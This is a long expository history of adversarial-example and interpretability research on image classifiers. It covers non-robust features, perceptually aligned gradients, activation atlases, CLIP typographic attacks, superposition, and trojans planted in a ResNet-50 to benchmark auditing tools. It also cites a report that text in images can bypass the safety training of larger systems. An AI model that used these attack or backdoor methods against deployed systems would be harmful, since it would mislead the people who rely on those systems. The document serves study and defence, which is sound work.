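A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether the shape of an ear or a faint pattern that no person would notice. On this account, adversarial examples arise because an attacker can reverse the faint patterns without visibly changing the image.

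To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, chose a wrong class for each training image, and used 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network assign the image to that class. They limited the change to each image to an L2 norm of 0.5, which typically allows a change of a little over two levels on the 256-level brightness scale. They labeled each altered image with the wrong class, trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

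One version used wrong classes chosen at random. The other always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

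Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for shifted labels is more surprising, because a network that learned only the visible shapes from that set would call the cats in the test set deer and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the experiment with perturbations made against a robust network. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned the visible shapes. When the perturbations were made against an ordinary network, the new network scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the shapes.

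Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they recorded a robust network's activations in the last layer before the class scores. They then adjusted an unrelated image's pixels until its activations matched, and gave the result the original image's label. An ordinary network trained on this set was 85.4% accurate on unaltered images and 48.2% accurate under an L2 attack of 0.25. Under the same attack, an ordinary network trained on the original images was 4.5% accurate, and an adversarially trained one was 82.5% accurate. When they built the set from an ordinary network's activations instead, accuracy under the attack was 0.8%. The choice of training images can therefore make a network considerably more robust, but producing these images requires training a robust network first.

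The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images. This result fits a specific prediction of the theory, though five architectures are a small sample.

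These results bear on the dispute over filtering visualizations because Olah and Schubert had not tested whether the patterns they removed matter in photographs. The shifted-label network learned from adversarial perturbations and then classified unaltered photographs, so at least some of the patterns in the perturbations occur in photographs and help networks classify them. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that methods that impose human expectations on an explanation, including SmoothGrad and feature visualization, hide features the network uses. They argued that no explanation can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on non-robust features.

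### The Distill discussion

In August 2019 *Distill*, the journal that had published "Feature Visualization", published six comments on "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features". Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied to all six in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

Gabriel Goh pointed out that robust features could leak into the random-label set. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label, but each perturbation moves it 0.1 towards the assigned label. A new network could learn the feature from this small correlation, so some of the 63.3% may come from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had designed the shifted-label set to prevent this. In that set, a cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of 0.9, which teaches the network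 to associate the cat value with dogs. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. A feature can count as useful and non-robust even if it is the sum of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part. In the shifted-label set, an attack would reverse only the useless part of such a feature, so a network that learned the feature from that set would do badly on real images. The experiment therefore supports a stronger conclusion than the definitions do.

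Preetum Nakkiran argued that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and new networks trained on them did not learn to classify real images. He also built an artificial dataset on which ordinary networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, although the original paper's title suggests it. Their narrower claim was that fixing bugs will not remove the adversarial examples that do come from useful features. Because Nakkiran's examples neither transferred nor contained useful features, they support the proposed link between the two.

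Eric Wallace showed that networks can also learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels, if another network supplied the labels. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on those labels can learn the same association and do better than chance on real frogs. The relabelling experiment is therefore one case of a more general way to pass features between networks. It still supports the theory, because a feature passed on this way improves accuracy on real images only if it was already useful there.

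Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer wanted researchers to treat small perturbations as one part of a wider problem, distribution shift, in which a network is given images unlike those in its training set. They showed that networks can learn to classify images from high-frequency components alone, which look meaningless to people. Several feature visualization methods suppress these frequencies.

A later paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), examined whether non-robust features remain useful when networks learn in other ways. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) summarizes the result: these features work for training with labels but do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when researchers reuse a network for a new task. Non-robust features may therefore be useful mainly for predicting a dataset's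 labels. An ordinary classifier is trained to do exactly that, so an explanation of it still has to include them.

### Pictures without filters

The same MIT group then tested whether robust networks could be visualized without the usual regularizers. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the activations R(x) of the last layer before the class scores, which they called the image's representation. They started with one photograph x₁ and searched for a change δ that would give it the representation of another photograph x₂:

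minimize ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

In an ordinary ResNet-50, the search found an image that nearly matched x₂'s representation but still looked almost exactly like x₁. Two images can therefore have nearly the same representation but look nothing alike. In a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks, the search produced an image that resembled x₂. It also did so for photographs from classes that were not in the training set.

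Adversarial training affected how the network responds to changes much larger than those it was trained against, so the search did not make large changes merely because small ones were blocked. Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the image could move from x₁ and measured how closely its representation could match that of x₂. With the robust network, they found no close match until the limit was far larger than the training budget. Even under tight limits, some recognizable features of x₂ appeared in the image.

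For feature visualization, Engstrom and colleagues chose one coordinate of the representation and changed an image to increase it. They used no frequency penalty, random transformation or learned prior. The images this produced from the ordinary network were mostly meaningless to people. In the robust network, each coordinate produced a recognizable pattern that stayed the same whether they started from a photograph or from noise. The same pattern appeared in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most.

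That agreement matters because Geirhos and colleagues later found that visualizations and photographs can activate an ordinary network in quite different ways. However, the comparison was made by eye and covers only the last layer before the class scores.

### Alignment and distance to the decision boundary

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues looked for a mathematical reason why robust networks have readable gradients. They began with a linear classifier for two classes that computes w · x and chooses a class by its sign. The smallest change that reaches the boundary between the classes points straight along w, and its length is

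distance = |w · x| / ‖w‖

The gradient of the score is w, so the same formula also measures how closely the gradient resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues called this quantity alignment. It equals ‖x‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Alignment therefore equals robustness for this kind of linear classifier.

If a two-pixel image has values 0.6 and 0.8 and the weights are the same, the gradient is identical to the image and the distance to the boundary is 1. If the weights are instead 0.8 and −0.5, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the image, the score is only 0.08, and a change of length 0.085 reaches the boundary.

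Adding a constant b to the score moves the boundary without changing the gradient, so the two quantities can differ by up to |b|/‖w‖. A network of rectifiers has many such constants. Without them, doubling the brightness of an image would double every score, and the score would equal x · ∇S(x), as in the linear case. With them, it becomes

S(x) = x · ∇S(x) + β(x)

where β(x) collects the effect of the constants. Etmann and colleagues then derived a bound:

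distance ≤ alignment + |β| / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the predicted class's score and that of its nearest rival, and β and the alignment also refer to this difference. The distance estimate treats the network as linear up to the boundary. Saliency maps usually use the gradient of the predicted class's score alone. That gradient may point in a different direction from g, which further weakens the connection.

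They tested the theory on networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, without adversarial training. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The estimated distances agreed well with those the Carlini and Wagner attack found, so errors in the estimate do not explain the missing correlation.

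On ImageNet, alignment's share of the bound rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the networks became more robust. Etmann and colleagues conjectured that the penalty was making these networks more linear, which would strengthen the connection between alignment and robustness. But a clear gradient map for one photograph does not indicate that the network's classification of it is hard to change.

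Alignment is also an incomplete measure of interpretability. A method that copied the input image would score perfectly, and guided backpropagation nearly does this in a network with random weights. A gradient can therefore resemble the photograph without showing which parts of the object the network uses.

Ilyas and colleagues gave another explanation, which compares the gradient with the line between the average members of two classes. Suppose the averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the two features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The second feature differs little between the classes but varies even less within them, so it is very informative. The most accurate linear classifier divides each average by the variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. Its gradient points about 79 degrees away from the line between the averages. In their analysis, adversarial training replaces each variance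 s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ at 4, the variances become about 1.46 and 0.31, and the angle shrinks to about 20 degrees. The gradient now points mainly along the visible difference between the classes, because the classifier has given up much of the information in the second feature. The theorem covers only the worst case over possible averages, so with more than two features it does not guarantee an improvement for every task.

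### Perceptually aligned gradients in other networks

Researchers call gradients that people can read in this way perceptually aligned. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that they also occur without adversarial training, in classifiers that use randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Unlike in SmoothGrad, the smoothed classifier also makes the decision, so a readable gradient describes the classifier in use.

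*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), by Srinivas and colleagues, offers an explanation for why several kinds of robust training produce readable gradients. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to a realistic image can keep it realistic, such as lengthening a bird's beak, or make it unrealistic, such as adding static. If adding static hardly changes a classifier's score, the score's gradient has almost no component in that direction. The gradient therefore points mostly towards realistic changes, which people can recognize. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), Srinivas and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier has such gradients if and only if it is robust to unrealistic changes. They also found this robustness in networks trained by several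 methods.

This is compatible with the finding that non-robust features occur in real photographs if adversarial images are unrealistic because of how they combine features. For example, faint patterns typical of deer occur in photographs of deer, but probably not in photographs of cats.

The connection also seems to work in reverse, with training for readable gradients making networks more robust. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks* reports that Ganz and colleagues increased robustness this way in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already used saliency maps to guide training, and reported better robustness on four datasets, with larger gains from finer maps. Both results suggest that readability is more than a side effect of robustness, although the measured gain depends on the strength of the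 attacks used in testing.

### Whether a readable network is an understood one

A robust network's gradients describe only that network. Most organizations that want an explanation already have an ordinary classifier, and the relabelling experiments suggest that it relies partly on features a robust copy would ignore. A clean picture from the copy could therefore give a doctor the wrong reason for the original's diagnosis. Adversarial training avoids the main fault of the visualization filters, which remove patterns from the picture but leave them in the network. But it helps only people who deploy the robust network and accept its lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues' robust network was 12.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

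Some evidence suggests that the gradients of robust networks are informative as well as readable. Shah and colleagues tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) with a variant of ROAR, which removes pixels and retrains the network. They compared networks trained on only the pixels ranked highest by the gradients with networks trained on only those ranked lowest. The gradients of robust networks ranked the more informative pixels higher, while those of ordinary networks often did not.

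However, a network's gradients can look right near a photograph even when the full set of images it accepts as a class is very different from what a person would accept. The robust network with clean gradient maps kept only 41.93% accuracy under attack, so it must still respond to patterns that people barely see. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in the whole set of images that a network accepts as a class with those in natural images. The match was no better than chance for ordinary networks, and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

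The choice of gradient matters too. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to steer an image generator, cites Srinivas and Fleuret's finding that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. It describes robust classifiers as resistant to this, because the attacks used in training depend on the gradients. However, adversarial training does not protect maps of a single class score, like those of Simonyan and colleagues. Adding the same function of the image to every class score changes each score's gradient, but it leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues drew are unaffected by this change.

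Researchers now also use robust networks to help explain other classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for a realistic change to an image that would alter a classifier's decision, and uses adversarially trained networks to measure how large the change looks to a person. Such an explanation is an adversarial example restricted to changes that people can recognize. This restriction makes the explanation easier to understand, but if the classifier was not adversarially trained, the explanation leaves out non-robust features that may have determined the decision.

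Readable gradients can also reveal private information, because an attacker can use the same structure that makes them easy for a researcher to interpret. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained network to reconstruct what its training data looked like. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks* found that the gradients of adversarially trained face recognition networks traced the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face throughout the attack.

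## Using interpretability to find attacks: activation atlases, CLIP and planted trojans

Adversarial training made gradients readable by changing the network. Other researchers studied ordinary networks and tried to predict what would fool them. Someone who understands how a classifier recognizes sharks should be able to name an object that would make it label a whale as a shark, then check by pasting that object into a photograph of a whale. This is a stricter test than judging a visualization by eye, because the prediction can fail.

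### A map of averaged activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of what a whole layer of GoogLeNet represents. Pictures of single units give a poor overview because units rarely act alone, and there are too many possible combinations to draw, so the researchers drew only combinations that occur in photographs.

They ran a million ImageNet training images through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. A program called UMAP arranged these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations within each cell, and synthesized an image for each average. For an average v, they searched for an image whose activations h maximize

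(h · v) · cosⁿ θ

where θ is the angle between h and v, and n sets how much the angle counts. The first factor alone can reward an image for activating the layer strongly, even with the wrong mixture of units. The second rewards the right mixture. The search also used random transformations, as Olah and Schubert's had.

Each cell is also labeled with the class it most supports. Carter and colleagues estimated how much a set of activations h raises the score S_c of class c by computing h · ∇S_c, where the gradient is with respect to h. Grad-CAM uses a similar linear approximation but averages the gradient over all positions. The labels were fairly arbitrary in early layers, where a texture is weak evidence of the class.

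The researchers found the attacks using maps that compared two similar classes, such as "grey whale" and "great white shark". Each map arranged activations by how much more they supported one class than the other. One image on the shark side seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the top class became "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". On another map, a round metallic shape that supported "scuba diver" was most strongly linked to "steam locomotive", and they inferred that the network used locomotive features to recognize air tanks.

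In the third comparison, between "frying pan" and "wok", Carter and colleagues used the map to choose noodles as the addition. The noodles lowered the original class's score less than the additions in the first two comparisons had. They noted that the noodle images lay nearer the middle of the map, which would explain the weaker effect, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

They then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five images, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They reported that they found no patches to try for some pairs of classes, that some of the patches they tried did not work, and that they had tested only one network.

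An atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs. Hardly any photograph contains a whale beside a baseball, so the atlas could not have shown that combination. A person had to think of it after noticing that the network used similar features for baseballs and sharks.

### Written words as attacks on CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one part that processes images and another that processes text, and it scores how well a picture and a caption match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the units of the image part. They used pictures of printed English words, the photographs that activated each unit most, and feature visualization.

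Many units in CLIP responded to a subject in several forms. According to OpenAI's post announcing the work, *multimodal neurons*, a "Spider-Man" unit responds to spiders, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book character in costume or in drawings. By contrast, a person-detecting unit in GoogLeNet showed no significant response to drawn faces or text. Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that people could still recognize.

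They also collected more than 400 images that activated one unit to different degrees, and labelled them without knowing the activations. The strongest activations came mostly from African flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mainly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. An image optimized to activate the unit as strongly as possible would probably not have shown this dependence.

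If a unit responds both to an object and to a word, writing the word on something else might make CLIP classify it as the object. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack and found that handwritten labels on household items often changed the classification. To measure the effect, they placed a word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, then classified the images with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations. Without the text, the classifier labelled 74.2% of the images correctly. The table gives the share of images that it assigned to the target class because of the text.

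| Target class | Text added | Source of the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | Inspecting units | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | Trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | Inspecting units | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | Inspecting units | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a success rate of 97%. Unlike the attacks of Szegedy and colleagues, they require no gradients or access to the network, and Goh and colleagues wrote that a six-year-old could carry them out.

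It is less clear how much the study of units contributed. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed typographic attacks once the team found that it used text to classify images. Six of the nine attack words came from a brute-force search through short class names. Inspecting units led to "trash" and "meow", which this search could not have found because they are not class names, but anyone who knew that CLIP responds to writing might have guessed "trash". The dollar signs are less obvious, so they are better evidence that looking at units helps, although they made the weakest attack in the table.

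A catalogue of units is also incomplete. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit or simple combination of units that represented the city. Someone who searched for attacks only by reading the catalogue would miss any that depended on such information.

### Attacks that require no understanding

The fast gradient sign method fools classifiers without any account of what they have learned, so a successful attack does not by itself show that the attacker understands the network. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial patches, which an optimizer designs pixel by pixel, work much more reliably than the objects they pasted into images.

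In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort compared attacks that add text to an image with attacks that change its pixels slightly. CLIP classified 87.37% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and all of them once he had added a sticker with the name of the correct class. He then made small changes to the pixels of the labelled images, and CLIP confidently classified a picture of a frog with "FROG" written on it as an automobile. Fort could control CLIP's answers because he knew that it responds to writing, but an optimizer that didn't use this knowledge could override the text.

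An attack's success rate measures its strength, but whether the attack is evidence that someone understands the network depends on how the attacker chose it. An optimizer that adjusts thousands of pixels will find an attack that works even if nobody can explain why. If a person predicts from a description of the network that adding a baseball to a picture of a whale will make the network classify it as a shark, and it does, the description is probably at least partly right.

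That inference is weaker if the person tried many objects first. If one unrelated object in ten would change the answer by chance, someone who tried ten would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one that worked. The inference is also weaker if almost anything would have worked. A grey whale and a great white shark look alike, so covering part of the whale might be enough to change the classifier's answer to "shark". Carter and colleagues checked for this by comparing their patches with patches of random noise. Photographs of objects chosen without the atlas would have been a better control, since a real object might affect the network in ways that noise does not.

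Even in a well-controlled test, a successful attack supports only the description of the network that led to it. For example, someone may know exactly why GoogLeNet responds similarly to a baseball and a shark without knowing how it distinguishes two breeds of dog.

### Patches that people can describe

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. An optimizer searched for an attack, a person described what it found, and the researchers tested the description with ordinary photographs.

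To produce patches with recognizable content, they used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, and changed the activations in one of its inner layers. They searched for the change δ that solves

minimize E[ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + R ]

Here A generates a patch from δ, applies a random transformation t, and inserts it into a photograph x at a random location l. C is the classifier, and the loss L is small when C predicts the target class y. R penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. E averages over photographs, transformations and locations, so the patch has to work on images that were not used to optimize it.

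R can also include terms that make the patch look realistic and unlike the target class. For two of these terms, the researchers used adversarially trained classifiers because their readable gradients made the patches easier to interpret.

The patches covered one-sixteenth of the image. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The attacked network, a ResNet-50, gave the target class an average probability of 0.312. In a separate digital test, the average was only 0.0024 when small pictures of the target class itself were pasted into other photographs.

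When Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake bees for flies, an ordinary adversarial patch showed high-frequency patterns and no coherent objects, while the generated patches contained coloured circles. But the network might have been responding to something other than the circles people could see, such as the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues had described. Casper and colleagues therefore looked for a real object with coloured circles and pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had given "bee" a probability of 55% for the original photograph, and it gave "fly" a probability of 97% for the altered one.

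They also found that adding a blue object could make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one. Feature visualization would probably not have led them to either attack, because it shows what is typical of a class rather than what to add to a photograph of a particular other class to change its classification. Images synthesized for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

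This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers selected the examples. For most of the attacks, they allowed themselves up to ten natural objects, and they displayed the six photographs out of 50 in which the target's probability rose most. They called the evaluation a proof of concept. Non-robust features also occur in ordinary photographs, so the network may have responded to something in the picture of the traffic light other than its coloured circles. The result is therefore better evidence that a traffic light can make the network classify a bee as a fly than that the coloured circles are the cause.

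### Planted trojans

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's faults to check an explanation against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) got around this by planting 12 known faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears. They planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes through ImageNet with a few altered or relabelled images. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

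| Type of trojan | Trigger | Share of training images altered | Success on validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image, such as a strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a texture, such as wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph, such as a fork | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8–42.8% |

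There were four trojans of each type. For the natural feature trojans, the researchers changed only the labels. For example, they labelled photographs containing a fork as "cicada". They considered this type the most realistic because ordinary training can produce the same kind of association. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any image, and the other half worked only on images of one class.

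They first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's location. Most methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, even though this task was easier than an auditor's. An auditor who does not know about a trojan is unlikely to have an image containing its trigger.

The main comparison was between nine tools that synthesize or select trigger images without needing examples of the trigger. Four were versions of feature visualization, one produced ordinary adversarial patches, and one, TABOR, came from research on detecting trojans. The other three were the 2021 method and two new variants of it. One of the variants, SNAFUE, looks for natural images that affect the network's activations in the same way as the synthetic patches, then keeps those that best fool the network.

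For each tool, 100 people saw its images and tried to pick each trojan's trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool enabled people to identify the triggers more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style trojans. The 2021 method, its two variants and one version of feature visualization did best. People who saw all the images together did slightly better still, but the difference was not statistically significant.

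TABOR and feature visualization with Olah and Schubert's Fourier method showed no convincing success. Feature visualization worked better when a small network generated the image, so the way a tool represents its image can decide whether people recognize the trigger. Visualizing the target class also worked better than visualizing the ten inner units that most increased its score. Casper and colleagues thought that several units together probably represented each trigger. Activation atlases average whole sets of activations for the same reason.

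Three of the four best tools came from Casper's own work, so an independent comparison would be useful. The benchmark still answers the main objection to using attacks as evidence, because the correct answers and the success rate from guessing are known. A tool scores well only if it helps a person learn something true about the network. But the scores may overstate how well the tools would find real faults, because planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and an auditor has no list of eight options to choose from. With only 12 trojans, the ranking could also depend on which triggers the researchers chose.

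### Predicting and removing CLIP's failures in 2025

The activation atlas and the pasted traffic light both depended on a person to interpret pictures. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (ICLR 2025) automates much of this work. The method measures how a unit affects CLIP's output through the attention heads in later layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Each unit had a significant effect for fewer than 2% of images. A single direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text described that effect well, so the researchers could express it as a short list of words.

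Many lists contained unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. If one unit represents both, adding features associated with cars to another picture might make CLIP more likely to classify it as a ship. The paper uses such overlaps to generate many adversarial images containing visible concepts that the network wrongly associates with the target class. Having many images leaves less room to pick a few striking examples by hand. The attacks also test the word lists, since an inaccurate list should produce poor attacks.

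Understanding why a network fails should also help researchers repair it. CLIP is now part of many image generators and of systems that answer questions about pictures. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) reports that text in an image can still make CLIP misclassify the image, cause harmful images to be generated, or bypass the safety training of larger systems. The paper proposes a defence based on CLIP's internal mechanisms. If researchers have correctly identified the parts responsible, changing those parts should weaken the attack without much effect on ordinary images. This is a harder test than finding a single way to mislead the network, because a defence has to block all of them.

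## Superposition as a common explanation of unreadable units and adversarial examples

Some units in CLIP responded to things as different as ships and cars, and researchers used these overlaps to design attacks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that such units are hard to read because of the way a network stores information. They also found preliminary evidence that storing information this way makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. The team, from the AI company Anthropic and Harvard, included Chris Olah, who had worked on DeepDream and feature visualization.

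### More features than dimensions

In this work, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear or the colour red. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's activations, so the layer's state is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A layer with 100 units can have at most 100 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features, the network has to let some directions overlap, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates others.

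They studied this in very small networks trained on artificial data. The input x is a list of features, each of which is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of hidden units and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the network uses the same directions to write features into h and read them out. With five features, two hidden units and low sparsity, the network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. When features are sparse, it represents more of them, in directions that overlap.

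Suppose a network represents five features as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readouts of the five features before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The rectifier removes the negative values. A bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives, but it also lowers feature 1 to 0.69. This correction fails when features 2 and 5 are both active at strength 1, because feature 1 then reads 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31 although it is absent. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, this pair appears in one input in 10,000, so the average error stays small. An attacker, however, can choose inputs with the combinations that training data almost never contain.

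The same arrangement produces units that are hard to read. The two hidden units are the horizontal and vertical axes of the circle. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal unit responds fully to feature 1 and weakly to features 2 and 5, so its strongest images would show three unrelated things. Every direction in the plane also lies within 36 degrees of some feature, which may be why random directions looked as meaningful as units to Szegedy and colleagues. This last point applies less well to real layers, because they have hundreds of dimensions and a random direction is usually much farther from the nearest feature.

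A unit can respond to unrelated things for reasons other than superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists some of them. For example, a network with enough dimensions for all its features may still represent them along directions that don't line up with its units. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" which of their findings would carry over to real networks.

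### The best attack on five overlapping features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on a similar network that chooses a class. It has no rectifier. It multiplies the input by a matrix W_e to get the hidden activations, then scores each class c by how far the activations point along a direction w_c. To move the decision from class s to class t within an L2 budget, the attacker should change the input in proportion to

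δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The expression is the input gradient of the margin between the two scores, so the attack is the same L2 attack on a linear classifier described at the start of this history, applied to a network with a narrow middle layer.

In the earlier example with five features, each feature now has its own class, and the network writes and reads the features along the same directions. The table compares the best attack from class 1 to class 2 on this network with the best such attack on a network that has five dimensions and keeps all the features at right angles.

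| Input | Five features in two dimensions | Five features at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original class) | −0.69 | −1 |
| 2 (target class) | 0.69 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | 0 |
| Shift in margin per unit of budget | 1.86 | 1.41 |

The attack changes the unrelated inputs 3 and 5 the most. Direction 3 is 72 degrees from direction 2 and 144 degrees from direction 1, so raising input 3 by one unit adds 0.31 to the score for class 2 and subtracts 0.81 from the score for class 1. If the attacker could change only inputs 1 and 2, the margin would shift by 0.98 per unit of budget, which is less than in the network without overlap, so the extra vulnerability comes entirely from the unrelated features.

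Suppose the correct answer is the class with the largest input, and the inputs are 0.6, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The network correctly chooses class 1. An attack with a budget of 0.25 changes the inputs to about 0.51, 0.09, 0.35, 0 and 0.05. Class 1 is still correct and input 2 is close to zero, but the network now chooses class 2. If the features were at right angles, the attacker could make the network choose class 2 only by making input 2 larger than input 1, which would also change the correct answer.

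*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) uses this mechanism to explain why perturbations look like noise. A real attack would change many features slightly, and most of them would be related to the target only because they happen to share dimensions with it. The paper adds that the effect can build up across layers, because false activations in one layer become input to the next.

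### Elhage's measurement and three objections

To measure superposition, Elhage and colleagues added up the squares of all the weights in W and divided by the number of hidden units. Each feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, so the result is roughly the number of features per dimension, such as 2.5 for five features in two dimensions. As they made the data sparser, this number and the network's vulnerability to attack rose along nearly parallel curves, and the vulnerability more than tripled. *Toy Models of Superposition* also predicted that robust networks would perform worse, because they would have to give up superposition and represent fewer features. That fits the loss of accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues had measured after adversarial training, although they explained it differently.

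In 2023 Stephen Casper raised several objections. The first was that the experiment showed only a correlation between superposition and vulnerability to attack. A network that has to learn more features might be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use, whether or not their directions overlap.

Casper also questioned the "features per dimension" measure. In a classifier built from rectifiers without bias terms, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple the measure but leave every decision the same. Another researcher replied that Elhage's toy networks use the same weights to encode the input and to reconstruct it, so doubling them would make the output about four times too large. Casper accepted the clarification. The measure is therefore sound in the toy networks, but researchers cannot apply it to an ordinary classifier and needed substitutes for later experiments.

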